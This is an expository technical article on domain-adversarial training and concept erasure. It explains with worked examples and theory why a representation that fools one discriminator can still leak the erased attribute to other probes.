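# Why representations that fool one classifier leak to others: domain-adversarial training and concept erasure

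## How adversarial alignment and concept erasure hide information from a classifier

Domain-adversarial training and concept erasure are machine-learning methods for removing a chosen piece of information from a neural network's internal vectors. Researchers developed domain-adversarial training so that a model trained on one kind of data would also work on another. They use concept erasure mainly to improve fairness, protect privacy and study how models work. They usually judge either method successful when a classifier can no longer predict the information from the vectors, but a different classifier sometimes still can.

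Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict whether a tweet's mood is happy or sad. Its encoder, a small recurrent network, reads the tweet word by word and produces a vector of numbers, the representation, from which a classifier predicts the mood. Nothing in this training concerned the author's dialect. Yet a second classifier, trained on the finished vectors to separate African-American English from Standard American English, was right 64.5 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A network trained on the text only to predict dialect reached 83.9 percent.

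The concept is the label that someone wants to hide, in this case dialect. A probe is a classifier trained on the finished representation to test whether the concept can still be predicted from it. A discriminator also predicts the concept, but it does so while the encoder is being trained, and its errors guide that training. Elazar and Goldberg call the discriminator the adversary and the probe the attacker.

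### Domain-adversarial training

In domain adaptation, a developer has labelled examples from a source domain but only unlabelled examples from the target domain, where the model will have to work. For example, the source might be film reviews with ratings and the target book reviews without them. Theory from the 2000s bounds the error on the target by the error on the source plus, among other terms, a measure of how well classifiers can separate the two domains. This suggests making predictions from features in which the domains look alike. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (Ajakan, Germain and colleagues, 2014) turned this idea into a training procedure for a network with a single hidden layer, using logistic regression as the domain discriminator. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) extended the procedure to deep networks of almost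 any design.

A training step begins with the encoder turning source and target examples into representations. The label predictor works on the source examples, whose labels the developer has, and its errors give the task loss. The discriminator works on examples from both domains and estimates which domain each came from; its errors give the domain loss. Training then looks for a saddle point of the quantity

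$$E = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{domain}}$$

where λ sets the weight of the domain term. The encoder and the label predictor change so as to lower E. The discriminator changes so as to raise it, which for the discriminator simply means making fewer errors. With θ for the parameters of each part and μ for the step size, the updates are:

$$\theta_{\text{encoder}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{encoder}} - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta_{\text{encoder}}} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{domain}}}{\partial \theta_{\text{encoder}}}\right)$$

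$$\theta_{\text{label}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{label}} - \mu \frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta_{\text{label}}}$$

$$\theta_{\text{disc}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{disc}} - \mu\lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{domain}}}{\partial \theta_{\text{disc}}}$$

The minus sign inside the first bracket is the only departure from ordinary training. With a plus sign there, the encoder would make the domains easier to tell apart. Ganin and colleagues produce the minus sign with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator. On the forward pass, the layer gives the discriminator the representation unchanged. On the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient by −1 before passing it to the encoder. No ordinary function does both, so Ganin and colleagues call the layer a "pseudo-function". It has no parameters, and standard software can run the whole procedure as normal gradient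 descent.

An example with the two dialects as the domains shows what the reversal does. Suppose the discriminator is a logistic regression with weight vector u, and p is the probability it gives to African-American English for a tweet with representation h. The gradient of its loss with respect to h is (p − d)u, where d is 1 for African-American English and 0 for Standard American English. For an African-American English tweet with p = 0.7, ordinary descent would push h along +0.3u and make the dialect easier to detect. The reversal instead pushes h along −0.3u, and it pushes a Standard American English tweet with p = 0.4 along +0.4u. The two groups of vectors therefore move toward each other along u, the discriminator learns another direction, and the process repeats. It can stop when no direction helps the discriminator, so u shrinks to zero and every tweet gets the same probability.

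Training is meant to end with the discriminator at chance and the label predictor still accurate on the source. The developer then throws the discriminator away. Ganin and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which the source points form two interleaved half-moons and the target points are the same shapes rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units misclassified some of the target points. The adversarially trained one classified every target point correctly, and its target representations were spread evenly among the source representations.

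Ajakan and colleagues considered alternating between training the discriminator and training the rest of the network, each to convergence, but found that small simultaneous steps were simpler and worked well. The discriminator is therefore trained on a representation that keeps changing. Even if it ends up at chance, the best classifier of the same kind might still do better.

### Concept erasure

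Concept erasure targets any label someone wants to hide, such as gender, dialect or a speaker's identity, rather than just the domain. It aims to change the representation so that the label can no longer be predicted from it, while keeping the rest of the information.

Some methods hide information from a classifier while the model is being trained. Elazar and Goldberg placed a gradient reversal layer between their tweet encoder and a dialect discriminator. Their layer multiplies the gradient passed back to the encoder by −λ, so λ scales the discriminator's effect on the encoder without changing the discriminator's own updates. This kind of erasure requires access to the model and retraining.

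Post-hoc methods leave the encoder frozen and edit its output. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that wants to share vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can build detectors for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The same vectors reveal whether a patient had a chest tube. The hospital fits a single transformation on its own labelled data and applies it to every vector before release.

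Such a transformation can be computed with a formula from the means and covariances of the data. The formula follows from a result in *LEACE* (2023), where Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same mean vector. The eraser rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the part that correlates with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, this removes at most one direction. Among all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) that achieve the guarantee, LEACE changes the vectors least in mean squared distance.

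Other erasers require training. The algorithm in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) alternates between gradient steps that improve a linear predictor of the concept and gradient steps on a projection matrix that make the predictor worse, then rounds the matrix to a proper projection. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) describes this as a special case of adversarial training in which the predictor receives only the projected vector. Several newer methods drop the predictor and minimise a measure of statistical dependence instead. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), and Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), both use the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). A method can also combine training with a formula. Saillenfest and Lemberger, in *Nonlinear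 Concept Erasure* (2025), train a projection against nonlinear recovery but can run a LEACE step first, because the learned projection alone may leave linear traces of the concept.

Domain-adversarial training and concept erasure both change a representation so that the best classifier in a chosen family does as badly as possible. The developer chooses the family, which is the set of functions that a kind of classifier can represent, such as linear functions or networks of a given size. LEACE solves this problem exactly for linear functions. Gradient reversal approximates a solution for the network used as the discriminator. HSIC also fits this description, since Akbari and colleagues derive it from a search for smooth functions that reveal a dependence between the representation and the concept.

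Domain adaptation and erasure for privacy differ in their goals and in which classifiers matter. Domain adaptation aims for accuracy on the target domain, and the developer controls the label predictor. Ganin and colleagues therefore ask only that the discriminator's family include the label predictor's family. Traces of the domain that only an unusual classifier could find may do no harm. Erasure for privacy aims to remove the information itself, and an attacker may choose a classifier family after the representations are released. In the threat model of He and colleagues, the attacker knows the concept for some of the released vectors and can train any sort of model on them. Chance-level accuracy for one discriminator is therefore much weaker evidence of success in erasure than in domain adaptation.

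### Leakage and the chance level

Concept erasure aims for guardedness, which means that no classifier in a stated family can predict the concept better than a constant guess. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) define this formally in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. They take the lowest cross-entropy loss possible when predicting from the label proportions alone, and subtract the lowest loss that any classifier in the family reaches using the representation. If the difference is below a small ε, the representation is guarded against that family. A neural network may still be able to predict the concept from a representation guarded against linear classifiers, so a claim of guardedness means little unless the family is stated.

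Most experiments report accuracy, so leakage is the amount by which a probe's accuracy exceeds the chance level. The chance level is the accuracy of ignoring the representation and always guessing the largest class, which equals that class's share of the examples. With two classes, it is 50 percent only if they are the same size.

Accuracy can also miss information. Suppose 63 percent of tweets are in Standard American English, and a probe can use each tweet's vector to adjust that probability to between 55 and 70 percent. The most accurate guess is still Standard American English every time, so measured leakage is zero even though the vectors carry information about dialect. Under the loss-based definition, leakage would be above zero. Leakage can also be measured with the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. He and colleagues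 point out that its chance level is 0.5 whatever the group sizes.

A weak probe can miss information that a stronger one recovers, so any probe's score is only a lower bound on how much is recoverable. Akbari and colleagues report the highest accuracy among several nonlinear probes. Simai and colleagues train a probe with five hidden layers from three different starting points and keep the best result. They note that much earlier work used a single hidden layer of 100 units, which would understate leakage.

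Correlation between the concept and the task also makes a probe's accuracy harder to interpret. In one dataset that Akbari and colleagues use, 80 percent of happy tweets are in African-American English and 80 percent of sad ones are in Standard American English. A probe can therefore predict the dialect with 80 percent accuracy from the mood alone. Elazar and Goldberg avoid this by training and testing their probes on balanced data, while He and colleagues measure how well a probe predicts the concept among examples with the same task label.

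### Bias in Bios and the DIAL tweets

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of two datasets that recur throughout the erasure literature. It contains 397,340 online biographies in English from the Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The task is to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from their biography, without the first sentence, which names the occupation. The concept to be erased is gender, inferred from pronouns as a binary label. De-Arteaga and colleagues used 65 percent of the biographies for training, 10 percent for validation and 25 percent for testing. Gender and occupation are hard to separate in these biographies. Even after De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and gendered words such as pronouns, their classifiers recognised some occupations more reliably for one gender than for the other.

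In the version that Simai and colleagues use, 53.7 percent of the biographies are of men, which is the chance level for gender. A gender probe with 56 percent accuracy therefore shows 2.3 points of leakage, rather than the 6 points implied by a 50 percent baseline. The chance level for occupation is about 30 percent, the share of professors in the data.

The DIAL tweets come from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor's *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They matched 59.2 million tweets, sent by 2.8 million users in 2013, to census demographics for the neighbourhoods the tweets were sent from, and fitted a statistical model that links words to demographics. Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets that the model assigned to a group with more than 80 percent confidence, and built two tasks from their text. In DIAL-Sentiment, a classifier predicts a tweet's sentiment, which they inferred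 from its emojis before deleting them. In DIAL-Mention, a classifier predicts whether a tweet addressed another user, with the user names removed.

The concept in these tasks is dialect, used as a proxy for race, though papers often call it race. Blodgett and colleagues stress that not all African-Americans speak African-American English and that not all its speakers are African-American. The labels come partly from the words, so the text predicts them unusually well, which is why Elazar and Goldberg call this an extreme case.

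The chance level depends on the version of the data. Elazar and Goldberg balanced both tasks at 50 percent. In Simai and colleagues' version, DIAL-Mention is balanced, but 63.07 percent of DIAL-Sentiment is in Standard American English. A dialect probe with 65 percent accuracy would therefore show 15 points of leakage on DIAL-Mention but less than 2 on DIAL-Sentiment.

### How an unseen probe can differ from the discriminator

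An unseen probe is a classifier not used to train the encoder or eraser. It can differ from the discriminator in training run, model family or data, and a real attacker's probe will usually differ in all three.

Even a classifier that differs from the discriminator only in being trained from scratch can recover information the discriminator missed. Elazar and Goldberg froze their encoder and trained a new network with the discriminator's architecture on the same tweets, and it recovered some of the dialect information. A probe like this tests whether another network with the same architecture can outperform the discriminator.

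A probe from another family can exploit patterns that the discriminator could not represent. Suppose African-American English tweets lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and Standard American English tweets at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers at each point. Both groups have their mean at zero, so the dialect is guarded against linear classifiers, but the product of the two coordinates identifies it without error. Ravfogel and colleagues use four clusters, one in each quadrant, to show how a multiclass classifier can recover a linearly guarded concept.

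Finally, the probe may be run on data that the erasure method did not use. Elazar and Goldberg also ran their test on 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training. The issue also arises for closed-form erasers such as LEACE, which computes its means and covariances from a sample. He et al. note that a linear probe with a standard loss, fitted to its optimum on that sample, scores an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction. The group means can differ again on new vectors, so the guarantee no longer automatically holds.

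## What theory guarantees when a discriminator has been fooled

A discriminator at chance level shows only that one classifier fails to separate two groups of representations. Extending this result to unseen probes requires a measure of how well any classifier in a given family could separate the groups, and a way to relate results for one family to those for another. The measure comes from domain-adaptation theory, and much of the rest comes from work on generative adversarial networks.

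### Divergence and the best accuracy in a family

Let P and Q be the distributions of representations in the two groups, which may be two domains or two dialects. Let H be a family of classifiers that output 1 or 0. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, measure the difference between the groups with the H-divergence:

$$d_H(P,Q) = 2\sup_{h\in H}\left|P(h=1)-Q(h=1)\right|$$

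For each classifier in the family, the divergence compares the share of P on which it outputs 1 with the corresponding share of Q. The supremum is the largest of these differences. The divergence ranges from 0 to 2.

It translates directly into accuracy. Suppose h predicts group P when it outputs 1 and group Q when it outputs 0. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two groups, is

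$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(h=1)+Q(h=0)\right]=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(h=1)-Q(h=1)\right]$$

Linear classifiers and neural networks can always swap their two outputs, so the sign of the last bracket does not matter. The best balanced accuracy in the family is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}d_H(P,Q)$$

A divergence of 0.2 means that the best classifier in H is right 55 percent of the time. If H contains every possible classifier, half the divergence equals the total variation distance, and the formula gives the highest accuracy any probe can reach.

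Ganin and colleagues use this relation to estimate the divergence from a classifier's error. They train a classifier to separate the domains, measure its error ε on held-out examples, and compute 2(1 − 2ε). Like any probe's score, this estimate tends to understate the difference. Ben-David and colleagues note that finding the classifier with the fewest errors is intractable for most families of classifiers, so in practice people minimise a smoother loss.

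Sampling adds a second error. Ben-David and colleagues bound how far the true divergence can exceed the divergence measured in a sample. Their bound depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on 300-dimensional vectors, it is 301. With a million vectors from each group, the best accuracy on the full distribution can exceed the best accuracy on the sample by at most 6.6 points, at 95 percent confidence. With 10,000 vectors from each group, the bound is too loose to rule out any accuracy. These are worst cases over all distributions, and the actual excess is usually much smaller.

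### Why adaptation needs less than erasure

In domain adaptation, the developer picks a label classifier h from the family H and wants few errors on the target domain T. Ben-David and colleagues prove that

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

The first term on the right is the error on the source domain S. The middle term is a divergence over a different family, HΔH, which contains, for every pair of classifiers in H, the function that outputs 1 where the two disagree. Estimating this divergence from samples adds a sampling term like the one above to the bound. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in H can reach.

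The proof compares h with h\*, the classifier that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the share of target examples on which the two disagree. By the definition of the divergence, that share exceeds the corresponding share of source examples by at most half of d<sub>HΔH</sub>. On the source, h and h\* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

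The bound depends only on regions where two label classifiers disagree, so the domains may differ in any other way without affecting it. Ben-David and colleagues therefore reject total variation distance as "an overly strict measure" for adaptation, and add that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. In *Transferability in Deep Learning*, Jiang, Shu and colleagues (2022) describe a later bound that fixes one classifier in each pair as the one the developer trained, which makes the divergence smaller and easier to estimate.

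The family of disagreements between classifiers in H, written HΔH, is still richer than H itself. Two linear classifiers disagree on a pair of opposite wedges, a shape that no linear discriminator can mark out. Jiang and colleagues therefore assume a discriminator family large enough to contain HΔH. Ganin and colleagues require that the discriminator's family include the label predictor's. That condition matches a 2006 form of the bound, which uses d<sub>H</sub>, but is too weak for the 2010 form.

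Total variation distance is the relevant measure when erasure is meant to protect privacy, because the attacker chooses the family of classifiers. This measure is considered too strict in adaptation theory. Fooling a discriminator from a family H limits only d<sub>H</sub>, and half of d<sub>H</sub> can be close to 0 while the total variation distance is 1.

### Two groups with the same mean

A one-dimensional example shows how much a fooled discriminator can miss. Suppose the representation is a single number x, and the two groups, P and Q, are equally large. In both groups x is normally distributed with mean 0, but its standard deviation is 1 in P and 2 in Q.

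Logistic regression estimates the probability of group Q by passing a + bx through an S-shaped function. At a = b = 0, it gives every point a probability of one half. The slope of the cross-entropy loss there depends only on the differences between the groups' sizes and means, which are both zero. Because this loss is convex, a point with zero slope is a global minimum, so logistic regression learns a constant and scores 50 percent. Large positive and large negative values both come mostly from Q, but any positive b would raise the estimate for Q on the right and lower it on the left.

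A classifier with a single threshold t does better if it predicts P below t and Q above it. Its advantage is Φ(t) − Φ(t/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The advantage is largest at t = 1.36, where the two densities are equal. About 91.3 percent of P lies below that point and 24.8 percent of Q lies above it, so the balanced accuracy is 58.1 percent.

The best possible rule predicts P wherever P has the higher density. The ratio of the densities is

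$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=2\exp\left(-\tfrac{3}{8}x^2\right)$$

which exceeds 1 when |x| < 1.36. This interval contains 82.6 percent of P and 50.3 percent of Q. The total variation distance is the difference, 0.323, and the best balanced accuracy is 66.1 percent. No classifier can beat that.

The threshold rule and logistic regression both split the line at one point, so they belong to the same family of decision rules, but they minimise different losses. The threshold rule minimises the number of errors, while logistic regression minimises cross-entropy, which also depends on how confident each prediction is. Guardedness therefore depends on the loss as well as the family. The guarantee behind LEACE, the closed-form eraser that equalises group means, covers linear predictors under convex losses such as cross-entropy. It holds in this example, yet a linear rule still reaches 58 percent accuracy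 because the number of errors is not a convex loss. Even the AUROC of x is exactly 0.5 here, because both groups are symmetric around zero.

Adversarial training against logistic regression can stop at this point, because a discriminator with zero weight on x passes no gradient to the encoder.

The example also illustrates the adaptation bound. Two thresholds disagree on the interval between them, so when H consists of thresholds, HΔH includes the interval rule that reaches 66 percent. A developer using threshold classifiers across these two groups would therefore need a discriminator that can recognise intervals.

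### Which differences a restricted discriminator can miss

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce samples, such as images, that a discriminator cannot tell from real ones. In a GAN, P and Q are the real and generated distributions, and the same mathematics applies to representations. The main difference is that an encoder can change both distributions, while a generator changes only the generated one.

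Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, worked out the ideal case, in which the discriminator can be any function. At each point x it picks the number y that maximises p(x) log y + q(x) log(1 − y), where y is the estimated probability of P. The maximum is at

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

In the two-group example, this gives P a probability of 0.67 at x = 0 and 0.06 at x = 3. With equal groups, substituting the optimal discriminator into the objective gives an average cross-entropy of log 2 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between P and Q. That divergence measures how far each distribution is from an equal mixture of the two, and it is zero only when they are identical. So if the best unrestricted discriminator can do no better than log 2, the loss from assigning each group a probability of 0.5, no probe can recover any information about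 group membership.

The guarantee is weaker when the discriminator is only nearly fooled. Pinsker's inequality implies that the best probe's balanced accuracy is at most one half plus the square root of half the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the ideal discriminator's loss is 0.001 below log 2, or about 0.692, a probe could still score up to 2.2 points above chance.

The result assumes an unrestricted discriminator, but every real discriminator is restricted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, states the same condition and points out that actual training uses networks of limited form and averages over small batches.

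Liu, Bousquet and Chaudhuri (2017) showed in *Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning* that training against a restricted discriminator matches certain averages, which they call generalised moments. If the discriminator is linear in some list of features of x, then under mild conditions the objective reaches its minimum exactly when every feature has the same mean in both distributions, whichever divergence the objective was built on. If the features are the coordinates of the representation, the groups end up with equal mean vectors and may differ in every other respect. LEACE's formula gives the same result. If the features include x², the spread has to match too. Logistic regression on x and x² would find the 66 percent rule in the example, since the log of the density ratio is log 2 − 3x²/8.

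Liu and colleagues treat a neural-network discriminator as a large collection of linear ones, one for each setting of the hidden layers. To fool all of them, the hidden features must have the same means in P and Q at every setting. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) showed in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* that this is a strong requirement even for a single ReLU neuron, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. If the neuron's mean output is the same in P and Q for every choice of weights, then P and Q are identical, because weighted sums of such neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. In the example, the mean of max(x, 0) is 0.40 in the narrow group and 0.80 in the wide one, so one neuron is enough to detect the difference in spread.

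Zhang and colleagues use the loss to explain why logistic regression fails even though it is also a single neuron. If the discriminator's objective is the difference in its mean output between the two distributions, the neuron's full output counts. With objectives like cross-entropy, the relevant functions are those before the output activation. For logistic regression these are linear, and sums of linear functions are still linear. With one hidden ReLU unit before the output, an exact tie for every choice of weights would imply that the distributions are identical.

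Experiments can show only that one discriminator performs close to chance, not that every choice of weights would perform exactly at chance. The guarantee's usefulness therefore depends on how quickly it weakens when performance is only approximately at chance.

### From the discriminator's family to an unseen one

If every classifier in the probe's family also belongs to H, protection against H fully covers the probe, because the largest difference in the probe's family cannot exceed the largest in H. For example, if a two-layer network detects no difference even at its optimum, no narrower two-layer network can detect one, provided that the loss and the data distribution stay the same.

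To go up to a larger family, define the gap of a function g as the difference between its mean in P and its mean in Q. For a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, balanced accuracy is one half plus half the gap. Let γ be the largest gap of any discriminator function. Now suppose that a weighted sum of discriminator functions, plus a constant, stays within e of the probe g at every point:

$$\left|g(x)-w_0-\sum_i w_i f_i(x)\right|\le e$$

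Replacing g with this sum changes each group's mean by at most e, and so changes the gap by at most 2e. The constant w₀ has the same mean in both groups and drops out. Each discriminator function then contributes at most |wᵢ|γ. The result is

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_P\,g-\mathbb{E}_Q\,g\right|\le 2e+\gamma\sum_i|w_i|$$

Zhang and colleagues prove this and then choose the approximation that makes the right-hand side smallest.

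In the two-group example, the bound is exact. The interval rule outputs 1 when x lies between −1.36 and 1.36. It equals the function "x is above −1.36" minus the function "x is above 1.36", so e is zero and the absolute weights add up to 2. The best threshold has a gap of 0.161, and twice that is the interval rule's actual gap, 0.323. If the discriminator functions are linear in x, they cannot approximate the interval rule well. Any linear function with a nonzero slope is unbounded, and the best constant, one half, is always 0.5 away from a rule that outputs 0 or 1. So e is 0.5 and 2e is 1. Since no classifier's gap can exceed 1, the bound does not rule out perfect recovery.

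Large weights make the bound vacuous in the same way. Suppose the range from 0 to 1 is divided into 100 stripes of equal width, with P spread evenly over the odd-numbered stripes and Q over the even-numbered ones. The shares of P and Q to the left of any threshold differ by at most one stripe's worth, so the best threshold has a gap of 0.02 and an accuracy of 51 percent. A probe that checks which stripe a point falls in is right every time. Writing that probe as a sum of thresholds takes 99 of them, one for each boundary between stripes, so the bound on its gap is 99 × 0.02, or nearly 2. No gap can exceed 1, so the bound doesn't rule out even a perfect probe like this one.

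Weights grow with the number and sharpness of a probe's boundaries and with dimension. Zhang and colleagues bound the gap of any bounded, gradually changing function when the discriminators are single ReLU neurons and the vectors lie in a d-dimensional ball. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is the neurons' gap raised to the power 2/(d + 3). Ignoring those factors, a neuron gap of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.1 in one dimension and 0.97 in 300 dimensions. To bring the bound down to 0.1 in 300 dimensions, the neurons' gap would have to be about 10⁻¹⁵². For representations of realistic size, near-chance performance by a simple discriminator therefore implies almost nothing about arbitrary probes unless something else is known about the data.

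The bound also applies to a probe's output, but a yes-or-no decision based on that output is a separate function. The weights in an average of discriminators add up to 1, so the mean difference in the averaged score cannot exceed γ. A threshold on that average can still separate the groups much better than any single discriminator does.

### Small discriminators, large discriminators and finite data

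A discriminator with limited capacity can always be fooled by something like the stripes. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) compared a distribution with a finite list of points drawn from it. They proved that a discriminator with p parameters cannot separate the two by more than ε once the list has p log(p)/ε² points, up to constants and further logarithmic terms.

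In erasure, one group's vectors could be spread smoothly through space while the other group's fall only on the listed points. With ε = 0.02, every discriminator of that size scores at most 51 percent, but a probe that checks whether a vector is on the list scores 100 percent. More training examples don't help the discriminator, because the limit depends on its number of parameters.

That proof shows that such a pair of distributions exists, but not whether training produces one. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) tested this on image generators by widening a five-layer discriminator in eight steps, from 16 to 128 base channels, with other settings fixed. The diversity of the generated images grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. The test was crude, with one architecture and one measure of size, but the result is consistent with the theory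 that a small discriminator can fail to detect a lack of diversity.

A larger discriminator may help, but it needs more data. Two finite samples from the same high-dimensional normal distribution have no points in common, so an unrestricted discriminator can memorise them and separate them perfectly. Arora and colleagues show that the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a normal distribution and a finite sample from it takes its maximum value, log 2. A developer who trained an encoder against such a discriminator would be erasing chance differences between the samples.

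Zhang and colleagues call this the trade-off between discrimination and generalisation. Their bound on the gap in the population includes a term for how well the discriminator family can fit random labels, which grows with the size of the family and shrinks with more data. For a single ReLU neuron, this term shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, however large the generator is. A small family's result is therefore reliable, but it covers only the differences that family can detect. Erasure needs the broader test of a large family, whose result on the training sample may not hold for new vectors. The same problem arises in domain adaptation. Jiang and colleagues observe that the divergence terms become meaningless when the allowed family is too large, as is common with deep networks, and they see pre-training as a way to narrow it.

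The trade-off can be avoided if enough is known about the distributions. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai, Ma and Risteski, 2018) designs discriminators for particular kinds of generator. Suppose both groups are known to be normal, with bounded means and with standard deviations bounded above and below in every direction. The paper proves that the largest gap between the groups in any single ReLU neuron's average output then bounds the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In d dimensions the two quantities can differ by a factor of about √d times the ratio of the largest to the smallest allowed standard deviation, which is far milder than the exponent in the general bound. Under these assumptions, if no single ReLU neuron shows a gap, no probe can distinguish the groups.

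Such knowledge is rarely available in concept erasure. A deep encoder's outputs need not be normally distributed within each group, and training against a discriminator may change the shape of their distribution. Bai and colleagues also suspect that real GANs lack diversity more because of poor optimisation than because of weak discriminators. This raises the separate problem that training may never reach the game's equilibrium.

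### Perfect alignment of the wrong classes

Even complete alignment can ruin performance on the task. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2018) considers domains whose inputs never overlap, such as black-and-white handwritten digits and colour photographs of house numbers. It assumes an encoder that can compute any function. Such an encoder can treat each domain separately because no input belongs to both.

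Suppose each domain is half class A and half class B. The encoder can map source examples of A to one point and source examples of B to another, but swap the two points for target examples. The two domains then have identical distributions of representations, so no discriminator can beat chance. Yet a label classifier that is right on every source example will be wrong on every target example.

In the adaptation bound for this representation, the source error and the divergence are both zero, so the only remaining term is λ, the lowest combined source and target error that any single classifier can achieve. Any classifier that is right at a point for one domain is wrong there for the other, so the two errors always add up to 1, and λ is 1. The developer can't measure λ because they have no target labels.

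Shu and colleagues tested a related prediction by training a network on handwritten digits, adapting it to house numbers, and varying the layer at which they aligned the domains. The encoder has more freedom when there are more layers before the alignment. When they aligned the layer just before the output, source accuracy was 98.6 percent and the estimated Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.002, but target accuracy was 35.0 percent. When they aligned five layers earlier, the divergence was at least 0.486 and target accuracy was 60.3 percent. Training was unstable in two of the eight settings.

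Low divergence and high source accuracy were clearly not enough for good adaptation. It is less certain whether the late layers were aligned, because Shu and colleagues estimated the divergence with logistic regression. This gives only a lower bound, which can be zero even when the distributions differ, as in the example of the two normal groups. They also caution that their proof assumes unlimited capacity and perfect optimisation. They take the practical success of domain-adversarial training as a sign that ordinary convolutional networks and gradient descent rule out many of the harmful solutions.

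The swap is a smaller danger for erasure during training, because the developer usually has task labels for both groups. If an encoder swapped happy and sad tweets in one dialect, the task loss would rise at once. But an encoder that can compute any function creates another risk for erasure, because it could arrange the two dialects in alternating stripes. With enough stripes, a threshold discriminator's domain loss would be almost as close to chance as if the encoder had removed the information, so striping and removal would score almost equally on the training objective.

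### Predictions for erasure

These results are upper limits on leakage. Where a limit is low, a high probe score means that one of the assumptions has failed. Where the limit is high or absent, leakage is possible but need not occur, since the encoder may have removed more than the discriminator forced it to. With that difference in mind, the theory leads to the following expectations:

- A fresh probe from the discriminator's own family, or from a smaller one, should stay at chance if it uses the same loss and the discriminator was the best in its family. If it does find the concept, either training stopped short of that optimum or the training sample misrepresented the population.
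- Erasure that only equalises group means should hold against logistic regression. It can fail against any probe that responds to spread or to products of coordinates, and a linear threshold chosen to minimise errors may also gain a few points.
- A probe somewhat larger than the discriminator should gain little if its weights are small and the discriminator's gap was close to zero. Leakage can rise as the probe becomes wider or its weights larger.
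- Nearest-neighbour classifiers, deep decision trees and kernel methods with narrow kernels can draw many sharp boundaries. A fooled neural discriminator gives almost no protection against them, especially when the representation has hundreds of dimensions.
- More training data should make a result more stable on new vectors, but will not by itself extend it to richer families. A larger discriminator can extend it, as long as there is enough data to keep it from memorising the sample.
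- Only identical distributions in all groups, which is to say independence between representation and concept, protect against every probe. HSIC with characteristic kernels aims at this condition directly.

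## Conditions under which no classifier could recover the concept

If a representation is independent of the concept, no probe can recover the concept from it. However, independence is hard to verify from a sample of vectors, and enforcing it can reduce accuracy on the task.

### Total variation distance and the best probe

Suppose a representation takes only three values. In group P, 50 percent of examples have the first value, 30 percent the second and 20 percent the third. In group Q, the shares are 40, 30 and 30 percent. The best probe guesses P for the first value and Q for the third, and both guesses are equally accurate for the second. If it guesses P for the second value, it is right for 80 percent of P and 30 percent of Q, which gives a balanced accuracy of 55 percent.

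In general, let p(z) and q(z) be the probabilities of the value z in the two groups. The best probe picks the group with the higher probability at each z, and its balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z \max\left(p(z),q(z)\right)=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,TV(P,Q),\qquad TV(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z\left|p(z)-q(z)\right|$$

The two sides are equal because the larger of two numbers is their average plus half the difference between them, and each group's probabilities add up to 1. For continuous representations, integrals replace the sums. In the example, the distance is 0.1.

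Every probe performs at chance if and only if the distance between the two groups' distributions of representations is zero, which means that the representation and the concept are independent. With more than two groups, all of them must have the same distribution.

Research on fairness usually reports the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of positive decisions. A classifier that decides who gets a loan is also a yes-or-no function of the representation, so its gap cannot exceed the total variation distance. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) uses this link to turn a bound on the gap into a bound on a probe's balanced accuracy, and vice versa. If no classifier's gap can exceed T, no probe's balanced accuracy can exceed one half plus T/2.

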